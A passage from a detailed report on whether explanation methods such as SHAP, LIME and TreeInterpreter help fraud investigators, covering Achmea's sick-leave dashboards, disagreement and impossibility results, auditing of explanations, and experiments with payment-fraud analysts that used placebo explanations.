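Each tree trains on a random sample of the policies, so developers can test the forest by scoring each policy with only the trees that did not train on it. The share of wrong answers in this test is called the out-of-bag error, and here it was 27.7 percent. Collaris and colleagues do not report the error separately for fraudulent and honest policies. If it was the same for both, the model would catch about 93 of the 129 labelled frauds and flag about 11,000 other policies, or one labelled fraud in roughly every 120 flags.

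### Two dashboards and three techniques

The feature dashboard lists the policy's features in a table, with the most important at the top. Beside each feature, a bar shows how much it contributed to the score, and a curve shows how the score would change if the feature had another value. A third chart compares the policy with the fraudulent and honest cases in the training data.

The rule dashboard is a diagram that branches from left to right. It starts with the model's estimated probability of fraud, splits into the rules that support each outcome, and then splits each rule into its conditions. Thicker bands mark more important rules and conditions. The rules simplify the model, so the dashboard also shows a measure of how closely they match it.

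The contribution bars come from following the policy down each tree. Every point in a tree holds some of the training cases, and a certain share of those are fraudulent. When a question about a feature moves the policy from one point (the parent) to the next (the child), the method credits that feature with the change in the share:

credit = fraud share at child − fraud share at parent

It adds up each feature's credits along the path and averages them over all the trees.

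The curves show partial dependence. The software makes copies of the policy that differ only in one feature, with values spaced evenly over that feature's range, and runs the model on each copy.

Collaris and colleagues assembled the third technique, local rule extraction, from existing methods:

1. Generate artificial policies close to the flagged one, and let the model classify them.
2. Take the path that the flagged policy follows through each tree, and write it as a rule.
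3. Delete any condition whose removal makes little difference to the rule's predictions for the artificial policies, then delete duplicate rules.
4. Train another random forest to predict the model's classifications from the rules that each artificial policy satisfies. Keep the rules that this forest relies on most.

These techniques can disagree even when the software calculates each one correctly. Mill Lane, the invented clinic from the discussion of SHAP, scores 70 with both many visits and top-priced codes, 30 with only many visits, 20 with only top-priced codes, and 10 with neither. Suppose the model is a single decision tree that splits on visits first.

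| Technique | Visits per patient | Top-priced codes | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution along the path | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 | Codes |
| SHAP | 35 | 25 | Visits |
| Partial dependence (fall in score if the feature were ordinary) | 70 − 20 = 50 | 70 − 30 = 40 | Visits |
| Local rule | Part of the rule | Part of the rule | Neither |

All four rows describe the same score. The first row depends on the order of the tree's questions, SHAP averages over both orders, and partial dependence starts from the finished score and changes one feature. An investigator who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude either that the codes matter most or that the visits do.

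### What the experts made of them

Collaris and colleagues showed the results for the sick-leave data to five fraud experts. The experts were very positive and considered the dashboards highly useful for understanding a case faster. They preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise, to the partial dependence curves, most of which were almost flat.

The three techniques disagreed on the real policies. The features with the highest contributions were not the ones with the most variable curves, and the most important rules used yet another set. The fraud experts and the company's data science teams still trusted the explanations and did not question their validity, "even when provoked". Collaris and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, a term they take from the psychologist Frank Keil for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do.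 For example, many people feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to describe it step by step.

The flat curves deserved more attention than they got. Collaris and colleagues explain that no single feature had much effect on the model's score because the model relied on several features together. For example, if a model flags any policy with at least two of three warning signs, a policy with all three stays flagged whichever one the software removes. All three curves are then flat, even though the signs caused the flag. The curves came directly from the model's scores and gave the experts reason not to look for one decisive feature. The experts preferred the rules, which were produced less directly, through sampling, pruning and a second model.

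The experts also mistook correlations for causes. If long absences raised the score, that could be because Achmea had investigated long absences more often.

Some explanations were odd because Achmea's systems had filled some missing values with numbers such as 9999. This could produce a condition like "fraud when the duration of sickness is less than 50 years". An expert who took that literally would learn nothing about the policyholder, since nobody's sick leave lasts 50 years. The condition separates policies with a recorded duration from those without one.

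According to the paper's abstract, the dashboards dramatically speed up the filtering of potential fraud cases. But the paper reports no timings, no comparison with experts who had only the score, and no count of correct decisions. Its evidence is the opinion of five people who had also accepted conflicting explanations without objection. They may well have worked faster, but they could have done so by checking less, and only a controlled test of their decisions could show whether that happened. Collaris and colleagues themselves warn that such readiness to trust is dangerous for research that evaluates explanations by asking users.

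### Removing features and repeating the explanation

Researchers can test faithfulness without users by comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour. One way is to remove the features the explanation ranks highest. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called "remove and retrain", in which developers retrain the model without those features. If its predictions get much worse, the features mattered.

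A small drop is harder to interpret, because a model retrained without visits per patient may rely on dollars billed per patient, which carries almost the same information. The retrained model is also different from the one that flagged the clinic. Krishna and colleagues add that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, in which case they cannot run this test.

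An easier test is to repeat the explanation on the same case. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs can give different answers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, is exact, so it always passes this test. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports no variation across ten runs on the same input.

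In a harder test, Patel grouped one continuous feature, age, into bands, which should make little difference. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of cases, but in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed a lot while the class stayed the same. The features' ranking barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that an investigator may be safer relying on a feature's rank, such as "visits per patient ranked first", than on a number such as "+35".

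Retraining can also change the order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained the same kind of model on the same data with different random starting points and compared which features SHAP ranked highest. The rankings were unstable in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. The paper also proves that when features are correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run a model that relies on the second, so a ranking that describes each model correctly must change from run to run.

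They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting features as tied when the data cannot separate them. The average is stable but, like the averaged chart in the Belgian study, does not describe any one model. The problem affects random forests, the type of model Achmea used, less than models that build each tree to correct the previous ones. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, who had a computer check the proofs. That check does not confirm the 68 percent figure or the assumptions behind the more detailed results.

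*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also found that explanations disagreed, but it compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8 percent they shared none of the three. If an insurer replaced its model with an equally accurate one, a provider could therefore still be flagged but be given different reasons.

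### The disagreement problem

A third test compares the explanations that different methods give for the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them said they had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the score up or down. All but one said the raw numbers from different methods can't be compared directly.

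The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose SHAP's top three features for a clinic are visits, codes and growth, in that order, while LIME's are codes, visits and a change of owner. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two of three features. Rank agreement is 0, because neither shared feature has the same position in both lists. Two more measures also check the direction of each feature's effect, and the last two compare the order of any set of features the user chooses.

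Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on models for tables, text and images. The tables covered criminal defendants and loan applicants, not health claims. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, the two methods in 10 of the 15 possible pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendants' data, which had seven. It was either similar for the neural network and a simpler model or stronger for the neural network. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could run on the tree models, so the study provides less evidence about models like Achmea's.

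*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same pattern in credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but disagreed on the order. The feature LIME ranked first, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. Even two versions of SHAP can contradict each other when features are correlated, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). One version fills in unknown features from the whole comparison group, while the other uses only cases that resemble the provider in the features already known. The paper recommends using the first by default for tree models and discussing the second where the correlation is meaningful. A report that specifies only "SHAP" therefore omits information the reader needs to repeat the calculation.

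Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer. Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which tests plausibility and would favour whatever the reader already believed. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two measured faithfulness. The paper's figure that 86 percent had no principled answer is based on these 14 people.

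One proposed solution is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. An investigator would then not have to deal with conflicting charts, but charts that agree might still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

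A provider who sees "visits per patient +35" will probably assume that fewer visits would have lowered its score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference may be no better than a guess. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the case's score and the comparison group's average. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

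A model with only one feature shows why the inference fails. Suppose two such models both score a clinic with 30 visits per patient at 70, and both have an average score of 35. Visits are the only feature, so their share in each model is the whole difference, +35. With 28 visits per patient, the first model would score the clinic at 65 and the second at 75. The averages can still match because the models treat clinics with far fewer visits differently. A share of +35 therefore doesn't show whether cutting visits would lower or raise the clinic's score.

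Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They describe the user's task as a test with a sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour that the model has, and a specificity, the chance of not reporting one that it lacks. For any test based only on such an attribution, they prove that in the worst case

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test that detects the behaviour 80 percent of the time can then be guaranteed to avoid false alarms at most 20 percent of the time. Ignoring the explanation and saying "yes" at random in 80 percent of cases would do as well.

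This is a worst-case result for flexible models, and real models might behave better. So the researchers trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though they often failed too. None of the data concerned health claims.

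The proof fits neural networks better than trees, whose scores change in steps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also cover trees in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a simpler set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but becomes informative when the reader knows the tree is shallow. They suggest that developers disclose such limits on the model, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the case. The result is a problem for a model like Achmea's, because an explanation alone tells people least about complex models, which are the ones they most want explained.

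### Querying the model

The most direct test is to change the input and run the model again, as an engineer could do for Alder Street. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many queries it needs when the model's score cannot jump. For one feature, the chance of detecting an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in score worth detecting, δ is how far the feature may move, L is the steepest slope the model can have, and n is the number of queries. Five queries have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in score when the feature moves by up to 5 percent and the maximum slope is 1. Testing ten features in combination takes about 20,000 queries. The formula does not apply to trees, because their scores jump, but someone who has the trees can read the thresholds where they jump.

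The right explanation can make most of these queries unnecessary. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who cannot see a model but can submit cases and receive decisions with explanations, and who wants to know whether a given feature ever changes the decision. If the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, one counterfactual explanation is enough.

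Suppose the weights are 3 for visits, 4 for growth in billing and 0 for the owner's age, and a clinic scores 25 points above the threshold. The smallest change that brings the clinic to the threshold, where the decision changes, lowers visits by 3 units and growth by 4 and leaves age the same, which removes 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 points. The smallest change always alters the features in proportion to their weights, so an auditor who sees that age did not change knows that the model ignores it.

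Other explanations helped less. An anchor, which describes a region of cases that nearly all get the same decision, may add nothing in the worst case, but typical anchors reduced the number of queries in experiments. For decision trees, the auditor received the path each case followed. On a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find out whether the model used a person's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

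The one-query result depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, but become informative when there is a known limit on how fast its score can change. With a model made of 50,000 trees, an auditor would learn from one counterfactual about one way to change the decision, and little about the rest of the model.

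XAudit's main results also assume that the model's owner answers truthfully. But an owner can make explanations misleading, so an outsider needs some way to check them. An auditor can easily check part of a counterfactual by submitting the altered case and seeing whether the decision changes. It can be much harder to confirm that no closer case would also change the decision.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what outsiders can check if they see only a collection of cases, each with its decision and explanation. It studies explanations that are meant to describe the model within a small region around a case, as LIME's are. To check such an explanation, an auditor needs other cases from the same region. With many features, the regions can be so small that the auditor has almost no other cases from them. If a region covers one provider in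 a million, an auditor with 10,000 cases will probably find no other provider in it. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not correspond to a clear region.

They conclude that groups of users cannot audit such explanations by pooling what they receive, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. A clinic with one flag and one explanation is in an even weaker position. It can check the facts about its own billing, but only someone who can run the model can determine whether those facts produced the flag.

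## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

An explanation benefits an investigator if she makes better decisions with it than without it, even if she doesn't audit the model. Two experiments measured whether explanations improved the decisions of working fraud analysts, but on online card payments rather than health claims. The analysts judged orders from a web shop, spending about a minute on each.

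We know of no comparable trial with health-claims investigators, although one may exist. The closest study on health claims, *Collaborative artificial intelligence system for investigation of healthcare claims compliance*, includes a user study that supports the claim that the system's explanations are useful and understandable. *The role of XAI in fraud detection of insurance claims* (2023) draws on interviews with experts about how insurers handle different people's need for explanations.

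Recent work on payment fraud has moved towards AI agents that gather evidence and summarise cases. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. A supervisor could use this information to retrace a decision, but not to determine whether the system improved the analyst's decision.

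### From classroom tests to real work

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sort tests of explanations by how realistic the tests are. Functionally grounded tests, such as removing a model's top features, don't involve people. Human-grounded tests use people but simplify the task. Application-grounded tests give explanations to people who do the job, using real cases, and measure whether they do it better.

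The first test, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), involved 102 students on a machine-learning course. A model used census data to flag people it predicted earned more than $50,000 a year, and the students judged whether ten of its flags were right. They saw each case twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with a SHAP explanation as well. They were right 59 percent of the time without SHAP and 61 percent with it. An equivalence test supports the conclusion that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

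In their written reflections, the students said they relied most on the facts about the person, then on the confidence score. If an explanation matched their intuition, they took this as evidence that the flag was correct, which confuses plausibility with correctness.

The two payment-fraud experiments used professional fraud analysts, who know which details of a case matter, because students guessing incomes may not behave the same way.

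### Three analysts and 1,300 orders

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues recruited three professional analysts who already used the fraud-detection system under test. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that develops such systems. A random forest scored each order at an online retailer, and the analysts reviewed only the orders with middling scores, where the model was unsure.

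The researchers selected 1,300 past orders with known outcomes, half of them fraudulent. The analysts approved or declined each order in one of three stages. In the first stage, they saw only the order's details, such as the shipping address and payment history. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, they saw the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter credits features along the path through each tree, like the contribution bars on Achmea's dashboard.

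All three methods used the same display, so that the analysts would respond to the content rather than the design. It described the six features with the largest contributions in plain language, showing those that made the order more suspicious in red and those that made it less suspicious in green.

| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
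|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. With the score, they took about 15 seconds less per order, but their accuracy fell to 51 percent, about what they would have achieved by approving every order. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that if the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about eight times in 100. Jesus and colleagues treated p-values below 0.10 as significant, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The evidence that the score saved time was stronger, with p below 0.01.

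Analysts were more accurate with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but none of the gains was statistically significant. SHAP produced the largest gain, 8.7 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 18 points. Jesus and colleagues write that all the explanations increased decision time compared with the score alone, but their table shows that analysts decided slightly faster with TreeInterpreter.

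The analysts rated the explanation after each explained order, and they rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. LIME's explanations varied little. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in almost 90 percent of LIME's explanations. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two of their six features for the same order, so the disagreement between methods found in laboratory tests also occurs in a working fraud system.

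All three analysts reviewed some of the same orders, so the researchers could measure how often the analysts agreed. Any two made the same decision 77 percent of the time with the data alone, 63 percent with the score and 85 percent with LIME. They may have agreed more with LIME because it kept highlighting the same few features, but they could also have agreed on wrong decisions. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the shared set was too small for the drop in agreement with the score to mean much.

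### What a mistake costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a retailer loses more by declining a good customer's $900 order than a $100 one, and still more by approving a fraudulent order. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with a measure that accounts for these differences.

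They call it percent dollar regret (PDR). It is the revenue that wrong decisions lose, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ)v for legitimate orders declined + Σ αv for fraudulent orders approved ] / Σ (1 + λ)v for all legitimate orders

Here v is the value of an order. β is the chance that a declined customer gives up on the purchase rather than trying another card, and δ is the chance that the customer never comes back. λ is the customer's future spending and α is the cost of approving a fraudulent order, both as multiples of the order's value.

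Suppose a shop receives legitimate orders of $100 and $900 and a fraudulent one of $200, with β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 1.5. An analyst declines the $100 order and approves the fraudulent one. Declining the legitimate order costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 1) × $100 = $60, and approving the fraud costs 1.5 × $200 = $300. Perfect decisions would have brought in (1 + 1) × $1,000 = $2,000, so the regret is $360 / $2,000, or 18 percent.

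If she had declined the $900 order instead of the $100 one, the first mistake would have cost $540 and the regret would have been 42 percent. Her accuracy would still have been one in three.

For the real retailer, Amarasinghe and colleagues set β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and λ at 3. They print α as −3, but it enters the sum as a cost. With these values, approving a fraudulent order costs 3 times its value, and declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value.

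Some of these values are guesses. According to the longer preprint, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), the researchers could not tell from the data how often a declined customer completes the purchase another way, so they assumed half the time. They recalculated the results with many other values, and the arms of the experiment did not differ significantly in regret with any of them.

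### Seven arms, two of them placebos

The 2024 study used the same retailer, model and three analysts, but the analysts had not seen the orders before. The model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approved orders scoring below 500 (82.1 percent) and declined those above 617 (3.2 percent). Analysts reviewed the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's rules had flagged.

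Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the fraud rate at 15 percent, the real rate among reviewed orders, and used 500 orders in each arm. They also let analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) argues for a similar "don't know" option, because forcing people to decide can make them look more reliant on the model than they would be in practice. Senior reviewers usually reach the right answer but need time to research the order or contact the customer, so the researchers counted each escalated order as correct and added ten minutes to its decision time.

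Two of the new arms used placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain no information about why the model gave its score. Without them, researchers could credit SHAP with an effect that any coloured box on the screen would have had, perhaps by making people slow down and think. In the random arm, the software picked six of the model's features at random. In the irrelevant arm, it showed true but useless facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. It also chose at random whether each item appeared in red or green.

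| Information shown | Regret (PDR) | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Escalated | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% | 38.7% |
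| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce regret. Their accuracy rose because they declined fewer legitimate orders, but they caught about the same share of fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake. Accuracy is again a poor measure of performance, since an analyst who approved every order would be 85 percent accurate, better than every arm in the table. If fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13 percent, worse than every arm.

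None of the real explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds (p = 0.02) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 seconds (p = 0.03), in a regression that allowed for differences between analysts and in order value. The paper shows its 90 percent confidence intervals only as error bars on a chart. The p-values imply intervals of roughly 5 to 27 seconds for SHAP, 3 to 25 seconds for TreeInterpreter, and 14 to 42 seconds for the time that the score saved.

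These times include the ten-minute penalty, which adds about 35 seconds to the average at an escalation rate of 5.9 percent and about 13 seconds at 2.2 percent. Without it, the analysts would have averaged about 44 seconds with the data alone and 38 with the score, so most of the time saved with the score came from fewer escalations rather than quicker reading. They would have averaged 42 to 49 seconds with the real explanations and 49 to 53 with the placebos. Analysts therefore spent longer looking at an order with any explanation, even a meaningless one, than with the score and no explanation.

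The placebo arms did about as well as the real explanations. Random features gave a regret of 9.0 percent, compared with 9.7 to 11.6 percent for the real methods, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor. When shown random or irrelevant features, they rated the quality of their information lower than when they had the data alone, even though they still had the same data plus the score. But they did not escalate more orders, and their decisions were no worse on the measures the researchers tested.

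Real explanations made analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 12 percent of the time with the data alone, 24 percent with the score, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The LIME arm, where analysts were most confident, also had the highest regret. Achmea's experts showed a similar pattern when they trusted conflicting explanations.

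### What a null result can establish

Amarasinghe and colleagues report no evidence that the explanations were useful, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they were useless. The experiment with students included a test designed to show that two conditions were nearly the same, but the experiment with analysts did not. The researchers estimate the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, only for decision time, not for regret. Its power to detect the delay that explanations caused was almost 70 percent.

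With 500 orders and a 15 percent fraud rate, each arm had only about 75 fraudulent orders. Analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and about 29 with SHAP, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But they caught less fraud in all five arms with an explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone. They also declined significantly fewer orders with SHAP and LIME, according to the preprint. Explanations may have made the analysts more lenient, and a larger experiment might find that the explanations do harm.

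In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who both worked on the 2024 study, report simulations that also support the negative result. In a related project with Feedzai, researchers trained a model to predict whether an order was fraudulent from what an analyst would see: the order, the score and an explanation. If explanations contain useful information beyond the order and the score, such a model should be able to use it. The results agreed with those from the human analysts. Chen and Talwalkar caution that these simulations do not mimic how people decide, so they cannot show whether an explanation might help a tired analyst notice something she had overlooked.

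### Why the two studies disagree

Jesus and colleagues found in 2021 that the score made analysts less accurate and that explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score made analysts more accurate and explanations added no further gain. They describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so the two studies conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

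Part of the remaining gap is arithmetic. Accuracy depends on how many of the orders are fraudulent, because analysts in both studies were much better at approving legitimate orders than at catching fraud. The 2021 results can be recalculated for a 15 percent fraud rate:

accuracy = 0.15 × share of fraud caught + 0.85 × share of legitimate orders approved

With the score alone, this gives 0.15 × 25.0 + 0.85 × 80.4, or about 72 percent.

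| Information shown | 2021, as reported (50% fraud) | 2021, recalculated (15% fraud) | 2024 (15% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After this correction, the two studies agree to within three percentage points in every arm except the one with the score and no explanation, where they differ by ten. The claim that data alone gives the best decisions also no longer holds, because the recalculated figures for all three explanations are higher. Whether explanations seem to help depends almost entirely on how well the analysts did with the score alone. In 2021 that figure came from only 200 orders, so chance may account for part of the poor result.

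The analysts' expectations may also have affected the results. They were used to a fraud rate of about 15 percent among the orders they reviewed, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a sample with 50 percent fraud could have made their decisions worse. An analyst who relied on the score as usual would approve too many orders. That would explain why the analysts caught less fraud with the score in 2021, but not why they also declined more legitimate orders.

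The escalation button can't explain much of the gap. Analysts escalated 2.2 percent of orders in that arm in 2024, so counting these as correct added at most 2.2 points. Practice may also have contributed, since the same three people had taken part in the first experiment. The 2024 study changed the fraud rate, the buttons and the sample size together, so it cannot show which change mattered.

### What the analysts asked for

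After the 2024 experiment, the researchers interviewed all three analysts, who each described using the explanations differently. One used them as pointers to parts of the data, but only paid close attention if they had been consistent with experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked each explanation, and expected to work faster after learning to trust them. Because the analysts worked so differently, results averaged across them may not describe any of the three.

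The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data. They also wanted to know whether a reason matched their team's usual practice and how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier orders. One asked for all the important points in a single window, to avoid scrolling. Most of these requests were for ways to check the explanation, which none of the three methods provided, since a list of six features with colours does not show how often such lists have been right.

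*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts et al., 2019) describes a tool that shows a team's past practice by displaying similar cases with their outcomes. It finds past alerts for which the model's predictions had similar reasons. Fraud analysts at a large Dutch bank found the tool useful and easy to use, but the researchers tested its effect on decisions only with simulated users. The analysts' approval is weak evidence that the tool improves decisions, because the retailer's analysts felt more confident with explanations that did not improve theirs.

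Chen and Talwalkar argue that researchers should design aids for particular tasks instead of looking for general-purpose explanations. They cite an experiment in which participants did a simplified version of matching scientific papers with reviewers. Standard explanations made participants more confident but made their decisions worse. Decisions improved with an aid built for the task, which highlighted passages that a paper and a reviewer's profile had in common but did not explain the model. The evidence comes from the team that designed the aid, which had not yet tested it in real peer review.

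Results from other fields are similarly mixed. In network security, *ContextBuddy* (2025) gave people guidance on which features of an alert to examine. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 percent, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Accuracy on false alarms rose from zero to 53.8 percent. But a second, "iterative" version of the guidance left overall accuracy at 65.4 percent.

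*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on images with and without lesions, was 83.8 percent when the AI showed a heatmap and 79.1 percent when it gave only its output. They detected the same share of disease either way, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. A radiologist can look at the spot the heatmap marks and judge whether it is a lesion, but a fraud analyst who reads that an order's shipping address raised the score can't check in the same way whether the order is fraudulent.

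The X-ray comparison had no placebo heatmap, which could matter. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a test in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting words with LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Without the random highlights for comparison, LIME would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

### How far the results reach

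Three analysts are a small sample, even though they were all the in-house analysts available. The researchers assigned orders to the arms at random, so easier orders are unlikely to explain the differences. Their regressions also accounted for one analyst being much faster than the others. Neither step shows how other analysts would behave, at this company or elsewhere.

Every analyst worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so some of the time that the score saved may have come from practice with the experiment. Practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down again when they got explanations, but the novelty of the explanations might. SHAP was the first explanation method they saw and the slowest, while the placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation box. The analysts also spent only a short time with each method and, unlike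 at work, got no feedback on their decisions. Explanations might become more useful after analysts have had months to learn when to trust them.

The analysts mostly saw orders with mid-range scores, for which the model's predictions were uncertain and its explanations may have included evidence both for and against fraud. Medicare's contractors work from alerts ranked by risk, so the providers near the top may show a clearer pattern for an explanation to describe. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise the same possibility for other settings where people review only the highest scores.

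### What could carry over to health claims

The experimental design carries over best to healthcare claims. A trial with health-claims investigators would need an arm with the billing data alone, one with the model's score, one with an explanation and one with a placebo explanation. The studies of SHAP on health claims described earlier made none of these comparisons.

The gap between confidence and performance probably also applies to healthcare fraud detection. It appeared both with the professional analysts and in the paper-matching experiment, and it doesn't seem specific to card payments.

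The delay of about 16 seconds matters much less to a healthcare fraud investigator, who may spend days on a provider, than to an analyst who has a minute per order and loses a quarter of it. An explanation that takes the investigator ten minutes to read is worth the time if it prevents one unnecessary request for medical records.

It is harder to predict whether explanations would also fail to make health-claims investigators more accurate. A payment analyst has the order, the customer's history and the device details on screen, so an explanation can only point to something already in view. An investigator in a case like Alder Street's needs treatment notes and staff rosters that the model never had, and an explanation could help her choose which ones to request. Neither payment experiment measured this kind of benefit. A trial on health claims should therefore record which evidence investigators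 request and whether they decide correctly.

Percent dollar regret would also need to change, because it counts only the retailer's losses. A declined customer can often pay with another card, but a clinic that depends on Medicare has no such alternative if CMS suspends its payments. A measure that counted only the public programme's money would miss the harm of stopping payments to an honest clinic.

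Such a trial would also take a lot of investigators' time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent correct decisions, at the usual 0.05 significance level, researchers would need about 356 cases in each arm. With four arms and two hours per case, that comes to about 2,850 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one investigator's working time. Researchers would also need a reliable way to know which cases were fraudulent. In payment fraud, cardholders usually dispute charges they did not make. But patients may never see the bill for a health claim, so researchers would have to rely on reviews of medical records, which often cannot establish fraud.

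## Whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

Researchers can't easily test how investigators respond to wrong flags, because nobody knows for certain which flags are wrong. One team studying clinical diagnosis avoided this problem by training models to make particular mistakes, then checking whether explanations helped clinicians notice them.

### Models built to be wrong

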